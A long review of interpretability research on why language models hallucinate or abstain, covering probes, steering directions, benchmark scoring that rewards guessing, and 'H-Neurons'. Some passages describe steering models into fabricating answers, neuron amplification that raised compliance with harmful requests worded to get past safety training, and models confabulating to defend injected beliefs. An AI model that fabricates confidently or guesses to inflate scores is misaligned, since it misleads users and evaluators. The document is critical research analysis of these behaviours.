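The errors may have gone mostly in one direction because the labels are relative. If many "answer-promoting" components resemble the second example in the table of labels, they push toward abstaining, especially on unanswerable questions, and removing them raises the margin. General damage could also contribute, because broken text counts as an answer. Either way, the circuit does not simply divide into parts that make the model answer and parts that make it abstain.

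### A better decision from the same signals

The circuit still contains useful information. Nguyen and colleagues used the contribution of each component in the circuit to train a small neural network that decides whether a model should abstain.

| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 69.2% |
| Network trained on random components outside the circuit | 69.4% |
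| HaMI, an existing detector that uses full activations | 79% |
| Network trained on the circuit | 81.4% |

False abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network also beat the margin on two benchmarks it was not trained on, in all ten models and in two larger ones, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. The separate pushes evidently contain information about answerability that the model loses when it adds them together.

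Accuracy rose most on KUQ, from 71% to 92%. Questions about unsolved problems and future events may have a recognisable style, so the network could be responding partly to the type of question rather than to what the model has learned.

### How much does the first word settle?

The 97.6% agreement is good evidence that the first token usually shows whether a model will answer, but starting an answer doesn't mean the model has settled on a particular one. The words "Wilson Brown was born in" commit the model to naming a place without determining which one.

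*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined questions on which a model gave the right answer substantial probability but still answered incorrectly. The first token was already wrong in about 20% of these failures, while in the other 80% it matched the right answer and a later token was wrong.

Failures at the first token could happen because an answer can have several spellings. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right answer can start with "Saint" (probability 0.20), "St" (0.15) or "C" (0.10), while a wrong answer always starts with the same token (0.30). The right answer is more likely overall, at 0.45, but a model that always outputs the most likely token starts the wrong one. The 80% figure comes from failures on facts the model has partly learned, so it may not hold for invented people, but it does show that errors can start well after the first word.

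Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested how hard it is to reverse an early error. Akarlar ran 61 prompts 20 times each on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Of these prompts, 22 were about made-up things, such as "the Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics". On 27 of the 61 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. Of the 22 prompts about made-up things, 9 produced a hallucination every time and none produced a correct completion every time.

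When the same prompt led to both outcomes, the model's predictions usually diverged right after the first generated token. This is weak evidence of commitment, because different first tokens normally lead to different predictions for the next token, even if both sentences eventually give the same answer.

A patching test gives better evidence. Akarlar copied the residual stream at a single layer and token from one run into another and recorded how often the outcome switched. The first two rows show the best layer for each direction.

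| Copied activation | Outcome that counts as a switch | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| From a hallucinated run into a correct one | Hallucination | 21 of 24 |
| From a correct run into a hallucinated one | Correct answer | 8 of 24 |
| From a correct run on a different prompt into a hallucinated one | Correct answer | 6 of 48 |

Akarlar concludes that a model enters a hallucination easily but has difficulty leaving it. But when Akarlar simply reran the prompts, only 10.4% of the completions were correct. If most of the others were hallucinations, a disturbed correct run may return to what the model usually says. The control tests all concern corrections, so they do not rule this out.

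Correction also seemed to require a sustained change. Patching four tokens in a row corrected 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for one token. But the same one-token patch corrected 29.2% in another part of the study, so the difference may be noise.

### Doubt fades after the first invented token

A model's uncertainty can be high when it begins an invented detail and low for the words that complete it. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied Llama 2 and Mistral responses to tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarising it. They used a dataset that marks hallucinated words and measured each token's entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

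Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from truthful text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. Hallucinated passages had a median length of six to eight tokens, so most tokens in a typical passage looked about as certain as those in truthful text.

An invented town name shows why a fabricated answer might stay fluent and confident. Many names could follow "born in", so each one has a low probability. Once the model has written "Castr", far fewer endings fit. Suppose an invented passage has eight tokens, the first with a probability of 0.10 and the other seven with 0.95 each. The model would write this exact passage only about 7% of the time (0.10 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.07), but it gives nearly every token a high probability, with a geometric mean of about 0.72 across all eight.

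The reader doesn't see these numbers. An unlikely token looks the same on the page as a likely one, and the model processes it as ordinary text when it generates the next word. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai without hedging.

Snel and Oh's results may not apply to steered models. Their experiments used older models on tasks with a source text, and the strength of the first-token signal varied widely between responses.

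The uncertainty a model expresses can also differ from its internal uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) measured the two separately, estimating internal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If a model is asked for someone's birthday ten times, semantic entropy is zero when every answer is the same date and high when the dates all differ. Hallucinated answers tended to combine high semantic entropy with confident wording.

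The same paper found a single direction that controls how much uncertainty a model expresses. Steering along it to match the expressed uncertainty to the semantic entropy reduced hallucinations. If expressed uncertainty has its own direction, steering could make an answer sound assured without making the model any more certain. Some fabrication directions, such as the one for the hallucination trait, may also encode assertive wording.

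### Explaining away a contradiction

Models can also invent reasons to defend a false belief that researchers have planted in their activations. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked models for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, while adding activations recorded from a request about another, such as a quark. The models wrote about the planted topic. When Ou added a warning, one model's reasoning included a claim that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind in 29% of cases. Ordinary steering did not reproduce the effect, because the model wrote about the requested topic at low strength and repeated itself at high strength. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a model steered toward fabrication would defend its answers. Asking such a model whether it is sure may not help either, since the known-entity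 direction also moved Gemma's replies slightly toward "Yes".

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even without steering, training may incline models to answer rather than abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20% chance, for example, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none.

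If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, guessing has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. This kind of scoring can rank a model that guesses above one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

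Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score for four leading models of late 2025. The researchers did not tell the models how the answers would be scored.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a 1-point penalty | Penalty score with the check |
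|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With the check, every model's accuracy fell but its score under the penalty rose. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

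The researchers suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decide when a guess is worthwhile. When they stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so the models would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can count against a method that reduces errors, but not that such scores caused any particular model to guess. That depends on how developers trained and selected the model. The incentive to guess also better explains why models answer than why they sound confident, because a grader who checks only the birthplace could give "probably Chicago" the same mark as "Chicago". If accuracy scoring pushes models toward guessing, their margins on questions about unknown people would start closer to zero, and it would take less steering to make them answer.

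## Does the direction that detects missing knowledge also control fabrication?

Steering with a direction that separates known names from unknown ones sometimes controls whether a model abstains or invents an answer. In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka eliminated abstention by adding a familiarity direction and increased it by subtracting the same direction. The results in Gemma 2 2B were less consistent. Galeone and colleagues found several excellent detectors of made-up names in that model and steered it with four of them. Two had no effect on abstention, one made the model fabricate more, and one made it fabricate less.

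The researchers' explanation is that the direction that detects a made-up entity is almost at right angles to the one that makes the model abstain, so pushing the model along the first barely moves it along the second. The angle is weaker evidence than the steering results, because it depends heavily on a short list of words that they chose. Other experiments on the same model suggest that the layer and the tokens matter at least as much.

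### One direction for both jobs

Galeone and colleagues started with a behaviour that the same direction both detects and controls. When a prompt asks for JSON data, Gemma 2 2B always puts it inside code-block marks unless the prompt forbids them. The response therefore opens with either a code mark or a curly bracket.

A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's fixed output vector and the final residual stream. Adding a token's output vector to the residual stream therefore raises that token's score. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the code mark from the one for the curly bracket, and the resulting direction separated the two kinds of response.

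The direction also controlled the code marks. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 with α = 3.5 removed them from every response to 32 arithmetic questions, and all the answers were still correct. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect.

However, another standard method, taking the difference of means between the two kinds of response, gave a vector almost at right angles to this direction, even though the behaviour is so simple.

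### Six ways to detect a made-up name

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 50 questions about made-up things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real ones. They tried six detectors on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

| Detector | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Layer 5 onward | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
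| Entropy of the five likeliest next tokens | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One neuron (a single unit of an MLP) | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One SAE latent | Layer 22 | Active on 88% of made-up names and no real ones |
| Length of the name's input vector | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

The last detector works before the model has done any computation, so it must detect names such as Norlandia by their unusual tokens. Spelling is probably not the whole explanation, because the same attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although obscure names may contain rarer tokens too.

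### What happened when they used the detectors to steer

The researchers built two detecting directions. The first was a difference of means between made-up and real entities at the last token of the prompt. For the second, they averaged the output vectors of five tokens that often open a cautious answer and subtracted the average for five tokens typical of a confident one. They used the same method to build a direction for abstention.

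| Direction | Tokens added | Tokens subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Abstention | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

They then used the detectors to change the model's behaviour, with very different results.

| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add the difference of means | More fabrication |
| Add the word-based detector at layers 20 to 25, α = 15 | Fabrication on 100 made-up entities falls from about 70% to 40% |
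| Multiply the SAE latent by up to 50 | No change in abstention; two real answers lost |
| Remove the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separate the groups | No change |

Galeone and colleagues suggest that the difference of means backfired because it captured differences in how the prompts were built. Another possibility is that it partly captured the fabrication about to follow, since Gemma fabricated answers to most questions about made-up entities. The direction that Ardoin and colleagues built in Llama 3 8B may have done the same. Galeone and colleagues do not report whether subtracting the difference of means made Gemma abstain. If it did, the direction could be used as a control by reversing its sign.

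The word-based detector controlled fabrication to a useful extent, and it caused no abstentions on 50 questions about real entities. But by design it raises the score of "Unfortunately" and lowers the score of "The", which pushes the model toward abstaining. Calling it a detector and the other word-based direction a control makes them sound more different than they are.

### What an angle of 83 degrees means

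The cosine between the word-based detector and the abstention direction is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A push of length 15 along the detector (α = 15) therefore moves the residual stream 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 along the abstention direction and 14.9 at right angles to it.

The cosine of 0.12 is small but larger than chance would suggest, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The difference of means had a cosine of −0.06 with the abstention direction and only 0.11 with the word-based detector, even though both detectors separated made-up from real entities almost perfectly. Many different directions can detect the same property, so no single angle describes the relationship between detection and control.

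To bring the two closer, the researchers rotated the detector toward the abstention direction:

d_new = cos(θ) × d + sin(θ) × p

Here d is the detector, and p is the part of the abstention direction perpendicular to d, rescaled to length 1. The cosine between p and the full abstention direction is 0.993. After d is rotated 15 degrees toward p, a push of length 1 along it moves the residual stream 0.966 × 0.12 + 0.259 × 0.993 ≈ 0.37 along the abstention direction, about three times as far as the 0.12 before rotation.

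They tried six angles on 20 made-up and 20 real entities, all with α = 15. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 12 of the 20 made-up entities. The middle column below follows from the formula.

| Rotation | Movement along abstention, per unit of α | Abstentions on made-up entities |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.12 | 17 of 20 |
| 15° | 0.37 | 18 of 20 |
| 30° | 0.60 | 17 of 20 |
| 45° | 0.79 | 18 of 20 |
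| 60° | 0.92 | 17 of 20 |
| 90° | 0.99 | 16 of 20 |

An eightfold increase in movement along the abstention direction made no visible difference to how often Gemma abstained. If that movement determined the abstention rate, the larger rotations should have worked much better. But the push may already have been strong enough at every angle, and 20 questions are too few to reveal small effects. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't identify the best angle. They chose 15 degrees because it keeps most of the detector and adds some of the abstention direction.

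### Results on harder questions

The researchers then tested the rotated direction on 115 questions they had not used to choose the angle. Half of the made-up entities had obviously invented names, as in "What is the capital of Karvistan?" The others sounded plausible, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"

| Questions | Measure | No steering | Rotated direction, α = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 obviously made-up | Abstentions | 40% | 73% |
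| 30 plausible but made-up | Abstentions | 13% | 60% |
| 25 easy, real | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| 20 obscure, real | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| 10 real but invented-sounding | Correct | 60% | 60% |

Gemma wrongly abstained on only one of the 55 real questions, about Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. At α = 10 it wrongly abstained on none, but it also abstained less often on the made-up entities (57% and 33%).

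These gains are large for such small groups. The rise from 13% to 60% means 18 abstentions on 30 questions instead of 4. The exact rates are uncertain, since a result of 60% on so few questions is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%.

The test doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the researchers did not run the unrotated detector, the abstention direction or a random direction on the same questions. On the 20 earlier questions, the unrotated detector raised abstentions from 12 to 17, so it might have produced most of the gain here as well. At least two of the made-up names, Karvistan and the Treaty of Valmora, also come from the list used to study detection. That overlap matters less than it would for a trained probe, because the word-based directions come from the model's weights and not from its activations on these questions.

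### Shared words can produce the cosine

The detection and abstention lists share three words. Both lists add "I" and subtract "The", which makes the two directions more alike. "It" makes them less alike because one list adds it and the other subtracts it.

A simplified calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that all output vectors have length 1 and that different words have vectors at right angles. Each word in the detection direction then has a weight of 1/5 or −1/5, and each word in the abstention direction has a weight of 1/4 or −1/4. Only the shared words contribute to the product of the two directions:

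1/20 (I) + 1/20 (The) − 1/20 (It) = 0.05

The two directions have lengths √0.4 and √0.5, so their cosine is 0.05 / √0.2 ≈ 0.11, close to the published value of 0.12. Replacing "It" in one list with an unrelated word would double the cosine to 0.22, and removing all the overlaps would reduce it to zero.

The calculation shows that the choice of words alone can produce a cosine near 0.12, without any separation between what a model knows and what it does. It doesn't prove that the overlap produced the published cosine, because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so real output vectors are not at right angles.

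### How the researchers defend the result

Galeone and colleagues report a cosine between 0.12 and 0.20 in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. These models come from three families with different tokenizers, and the researchers argue that an accident of word choice would not produce such similar values. But they used the same two lists for every model, so the overlap could have pushed all four cosines toward a similar value.

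They also found almost the same cosine in Gemma 2 2B before (0.1197) and after (0.1200) its training as a chat model. Because both directions come from the output vectors, this mainly shows that chat training barely changed those vectors. But the activations did change with chat training. Real entities lay further along the detecting direction than made-up ones before it, and made-up ones lay further along afterwards.

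They list the words most strongly aligned with the direction in three models as further evidence that it captures a general concept. They built the direction from most of these words, including "Unfortunately", "There", "Paris" and "Tokyo", although they say these are not the words they used. "Sorry" and "Sadly" are new, and so are the Chinese names for the two cities in Qwen's list.

A better defence is the cosine of −0.06 for the difference of means, which used no chosen words on the detection side. But the JSON experiment weakens this defence. The difference of means there was also almost at right angles to the direction that worked, yet the behaviour was easy to steer. A near-right angle between vectors from different methods therefore does not imply that a behaviour is hard to control. The researchers accept this and conclude that the cosine can't predict whether steering will work.

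They put more weight on whether the controlling direction also works as a detector. The direction for JSON formatting separated the two kinds of response with an AUROC of about 1, while the one for abstention separated made-up from real entities with only about 0.7. This comparison still depends on the eight words that define the abstention direction, though it doesn't depend on an angle.

### Does copying the name drown out the signal?

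Galeone and colleagues also propose a reason why Gemma doesn't act on what it detects. At layer 25, Gemma gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99% as the next token for the Norlandia question. Removing the detecting direction from the residual stream hardly changed this. The researchers conclude that a mechanism for copying names dominates the output, and report that the rest of the activation was about 12 times as large as the part along the detecting direction.

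Despite that ratio, the detector direction carries more than an even share of the activation. If an activation were spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, the rest would be about 48 times as large as the part along any one direction. The imbalance was also greater for real entities, which Gemma answered questions about well, so it does not explain why the model fabricates.

The MLPs contributed more than five times as much of the detecting signal as attention did. When the researchers switched off attention from layer 17 onward, abstention on made-up entities rose from 60% to 75% and accuracy on real ones fell from 100% to 95%. Switching off attention from layer 13 onward destroyed the model's answers.

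### Making Llama fabricate

Unlike Gemma, Llama 3.2 1B abstained on all the made-up entities without steering. The researchers therefore rebuilt the rotated direction from Llama's own output vectors and subtracted it. At α = −1, where the subtracted vector was about 6% as long as the activation, the model fabricated answers about 80% of 15 made-up entities, and none of its answers about 15 real ones got worse.

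This example clearly shows steering toward fabrication, but the sample is small. The 80% represents 12 of 15 answers, and zero failures in 15 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20%. Steering in the opposite direction raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's abstention rate on 15 made-up entities from about 40% to 93%. Steering had little effect on Gemma 2 9B, even though its cosine was similar to the 2B model's. This fits the weaker effects that Ferrando and colleagues found at the larger size.

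When the researchers steered Llama too strongly, it repeated "Tok", the start of "Tokyo". They interpret this as the copying mechanism taking over. A simpler explanation is that "Tokyo" is one of the words they subtracted to build the detector, so steering strongly against the detector should promote that word.

Llama's normal behaviour also limits what the angle can explain. Its cosine was 0.20, still close to a right angle, yet it reliably abstained on made-up names and answered questions about real ones. Some information about which names are real must therefore reach its output, and Galeone and colleagues suggest that this happens by a route their directions do not capture. They regard Llama as evidence that detection and abstention are separate processes, but it could equally be evidence that they measured the wrong detector.

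### Why did one latent work when another failed?

Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time by adding a latent for unknown entities. Galeone's group amplified another latent for unfamiliar names in the same model and saw no change. The experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latent chosen for | Separating known from unknown entities of four types | Responding to made-up names and not to real ones |
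| Layer | 15 | 22 |
| Tokens changed | Last token of the name and those that end the user's message | Not stated |
| Strength | Add 400 to 550 units of the direction | Multiply the latent's value by up to 50 |

Multiplying a latent's value and adding a direction can have very different effects. If a latent is active only on the name, multiplying its value by 50 changes only that token, because the value is 0 everywhere else in the prompt. Adding a direction changes every chosen token, even where the latent was inactive.

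Multiplying the latent by 50 is not necessarily weak steering where the latent is active. Fifty times the median value Che and Li measured for the layer-15 latent is 240, about twice the value the published steering reaches. The layer-22 latent may have a different range, but weak steering is not an obvious explanation.

The best evidence concerns which tokens are changed. Che and Li, using different questions, pushed the layer-15 latent to a similar value. Abstention rose by 46 percentage points when the change continued to the end of the prompt, but by only 12 points when it stopped at the name. If the layer-22 latent is active mainly on names, amplifying it would resemble the change that stopped at the name.

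Token position might also explain why two difference-of-means directions had opposite effects. Che and Li built theirs at the last token of the name, and giving known names the values of unknown ones raised abstention by roughly 7 points. Galeone's group built theirs at the end of the prompt, and adding it increased fabrication. By the end of the prompt, the activation may reflect the upcoming answer as well as whether the model recognises the name. Brzezinka applied a familiarity direction at every token, including those of the answer.

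A change at layer 15 can influence the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that copy facts about an entity. A change at layer 22 is too late to influence those heads. It can still affect the next token directly, as the word-based directions did at layers 20 to 25, but only if it promotes words that begin an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues also found that late abstention signals were often too weak to change the outcome.

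**Type of latent.** *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes many failures to choosing the wrong features. It distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and proposes a way to find the ones that work for steering. A latent that responds to made-up names could be the input type. Galeone's group chose their latent for what it detects and do not report which words it promotes.

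So the two results do not contradict each other. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would add both latents' directions at the same tokens and matched strengths, and then repeat the experiment with the word-based detector.

### Can a direction restore abstention?

Che and Li also tested whether the model's abstention normally depends on a known–unknown direction. They changed an early layer so that unknown names looked more familiar, which reduced abstention. They then kept that change in place and restored the direction's original value at layer 15. If abstention depended on this direction, restoring it should have brought abstention back.

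The repair restored only 9% of the lost abstention in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Llama 3.1 8B. The early change may have acted mostly by other routes, or later components may have compensated for part of the repair.

The method can find a strong link when one exists. Che and Li applied it to 147 SAE features in a 70-million-parameter model that track whether a subject is singular or plural, and so whether "is" or "are" should follow. Copying the features' values from singular to plural sentences reproduced 95% of the difference in the model's preference. Restoring those values after an earlier change recovered 88% of what that change had removed.

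Those figures depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the residual stream. An alternative method matched the requested SAE values much more closely, but it reproduced only 80% of the difference and recovered 56%. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's values, so two changes that produce the same SAE values can affect the model differently. This is another reason adding a latent's direction and multiplying its value may give different results.

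### Seven models and no corrected answers

Made-up names such as Norlandia are an easy test of detection. It is harder to tell whether a model will correctly answer a question about something real. *Detection Without Correction* tests this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test.

They trained probes on the residual stream just before the answer and at its first few tokens. They compared the probes with a simple score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

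| Model | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Token-probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Token probability was the better detector in the five larger models. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the figures for Pythia-6.9B imply 0.101. A probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe worked better just before the answer than at the last token tested, with an AUROC of 0.663 against 0.580. The only other statistically significant decline was in Qwen2.5-7B, and it is not significant after correcting for testing seven models.

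The researchers steered each model by adding the difference of means between correct and wrong answers at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths on each model, and none corrected any wrong answers.

The result is weak evidence about abstention because only right answers counted as corrections. A model that switched from a false answer to "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. Six of the seven models also had no chat training, which might have taught them to abstain.

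A correction rate of exactly zero is also surprising. The accuracy figures imply about 2,400 wrong answers and more than 14,000 attempts to correct them. Even an irrelevant disturbance would usually turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. The rate stayed at zero even when the models chose their tokens with some randomness, which by itself should occasionally produce a correct answer. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed an answer at all, so the steering may have been too weak to have any effect, or the test may have been faulty.

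### Is suppression harder in larger models?

In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) argue that as models grow, detection of hallucinations improves but suppressing them becomes harder. They tested OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on 600 examples from TruthfulQA.

At each layer, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers, and they kept the best layer, which was about halfway through each model. They then picked the 50 entries of the residual stream that pushed the probe's score most strongly toward "hallucinated". For each entry, they set a limit b at the 80th percentile of its values on true answers, and reduced anything above that limit:

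h_new = h − 0.9 × c × (h − b)

Here h is the entry's value and c is the probe's estimated probability of hallucination. For example, if h = 5, b = 3 and c = 0.8, the method subtracts 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, leaving 3.56. It does nothing if h is below the limit or c is below 0.45.

The researchers applied this formula while the model was generating text, and tried five related methods on stored activations. They measured success by selectivity, which is the fall in the probe's score on false answers divided by the fall on true ones. A selectivity above 1 means that a method affects false answers more than true ones.

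| | OPT-125M | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.898 |
| Best selectivity on stored activations | 4.20 | 1.72 | 5.58 |
| Selectivity during generation | −0.26 | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Gain in accuracy during generation | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

Detection improved with model size, but nearly all of the improvement came between the smallest and middle models. The evidence that suppression gets harder with size is mixed. On stored activations, selectivity was lowest in the middle model and highest in the largest. During generation, selectivity rose with size. Only the shrinking gain in accuracy fits the claim.

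That gain amounts to only three more correct results in OPT and one more in each of the others, out of 150 examples in the final test. The paper also describes the measure as classification accuracy, which seems to mean how well the probe sorts true answers from false ones. Improving the probe's accuracy does not make the model more truthful.

High selectivity can also be misleading. Llama's selectivity of 5.58 comes from two small drops in the probe's average score, 0.0067 on false answers (from about 0.77) and 0.0012 on true ones. The same probe selected the 50 entries and scored the result, so the measure favours changes that the probe detects over changes that affect the output.

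Yocam and colleagues tested the models' choices on 100 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and fell by one point in each of the other models. They discount the results for the two smaller models because those started close to chance, but Llama and Phi-3-mini both started at 29%. A different method, which compares the predictions of early and late layers, raised Llama's accuracy by eight points.

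The three models also differ in design and training data, so size is only one possible reason for the pattern. *Detection Without Correction* did not find the same pattern. Its probes were most accurate in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and less accurate in both 7-billion-parameter models.

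## Is there one feature for hallucination, or several causes?

A direction that makes a model fabricate may do so by changing something broader. Adding a known-entity feature might make the model treat an unfamiliar name as familiar, while adding a direction built from instructions might make it act like someone who makes things up. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different about the answers.

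| What the direction moves | What else should change | What the false answers should look like |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement that the entity is known | Little: famous names and harmful requests get the same responses as before | Ordinary answers of the right type, as if the name were familiar |
| A readiness to comply with any request | The model accepts more false premises and harmful requests | Whatever the question asks for, including its mistakes |
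| A character who makes things up | The model embellishes even when it knows the answer | Precise dates and an assured tone, varying with the role the model plays |
| Recall of a strong but wrong association | Errors about well-known subjects increase | A real thing closely linked to the subject, given consistently |

These interpretations are compatible. One direction could affect several causes at once, and directions built by different methods could affect different ones.

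### A few neurons that predict false answers

The best-known evidence for the compliance reading concerns single neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six chat models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for MLP neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. They worked in four steps:

1. **Find stable answers.** They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining.
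2. **Locate the answer.** GPT-4o marked the tokens that state the fact, leaving out words such as "The answer is".
3. **Score each neuron.** The score is the length of the vector that the neuron contributes, divided by the length of the MLP's whole output. If those lengths are 0.2 and 10, the neuron scores 0.02.
4. **Train a sparse classifier.** It had to pick out the answer tokens of false responses from the answer tokens of true ones and from all the surrounding words. A penalty pushed most neurons' weights to zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

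These neurons make up only 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand MLP neurons, or roughly 9 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 160 in Mistral-7B.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on new questions and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. The table gives the accuracy for three of the models, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Made-up things |
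|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The results on biomedicine are the most informative, because the classifiers were trained only on general knowledge. The last column is harder to interpret because a made-up medicine such as "volor pri octacap" has no true manufacturer. Any answer is false, so a classifier that tends to predict "false" may do well without detecting much. Llama-3.1-8B's classifier did worse in that column than random neurons.

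### Amplifying the neurons raised compliance

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four tests.

| Test | Example | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | A question about the feathers of cats | Answering without correcting the premise |
| Misleading context | A passage with a false claim about Marie Curie | Adopting the claim |
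| Pushback | The user doubts a correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Harmful requests | A forbidden question in wording designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points, tripling the neurons' normal activity added about 6 points in the smaller models and 5 in the larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often as the factor increased, perhaps because strong amplification took the model too far from its normal activity.

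Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this reading, the same tendency leads a model to invent a birthplace or explain how cats grow feathers when a user asks.

The rise in harmful answers is the strongest part of the case, since a change limited to judging whether names are familiar shouldn't cause it. The other tests are more ambiguous. The misleading-context test was designed to reward models for relying on the passage they receive, so what the researchers call compliance is also the benchmark's correct answer. A disturbed model might also switch from right to wrong answers under pushback because its recall has become less reliable. None of the four tests measured whether amplification makes a model invent facts about a made-up person when it would otherwise have abstained.

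The H-Neurons seem to originate before chat training, which also complicates the label. Classifiers trained on the chat models separated true from false answers well above chance in all six base models too. In most models, chat training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of typical neurons. Since a base model has no user to please, a general tendency to supply an answer would fit this result better than a tendency to obey, though chat training might turn the first into the second.

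### Other neurons carry the same signal

A classifier can find useful neurons and miss others that would work as well. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together. A sparse classifier needs only one of them, and a small change in the data could make it pick B instead of A. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the H-Neurons have such substitutes. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on three sets of factual questions.

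The detection result held up. In Gemma, the selected neurons separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. But the neurons themselves were largely interchangeable:

- Of the 22 neurons that the three searches selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the search had left out.
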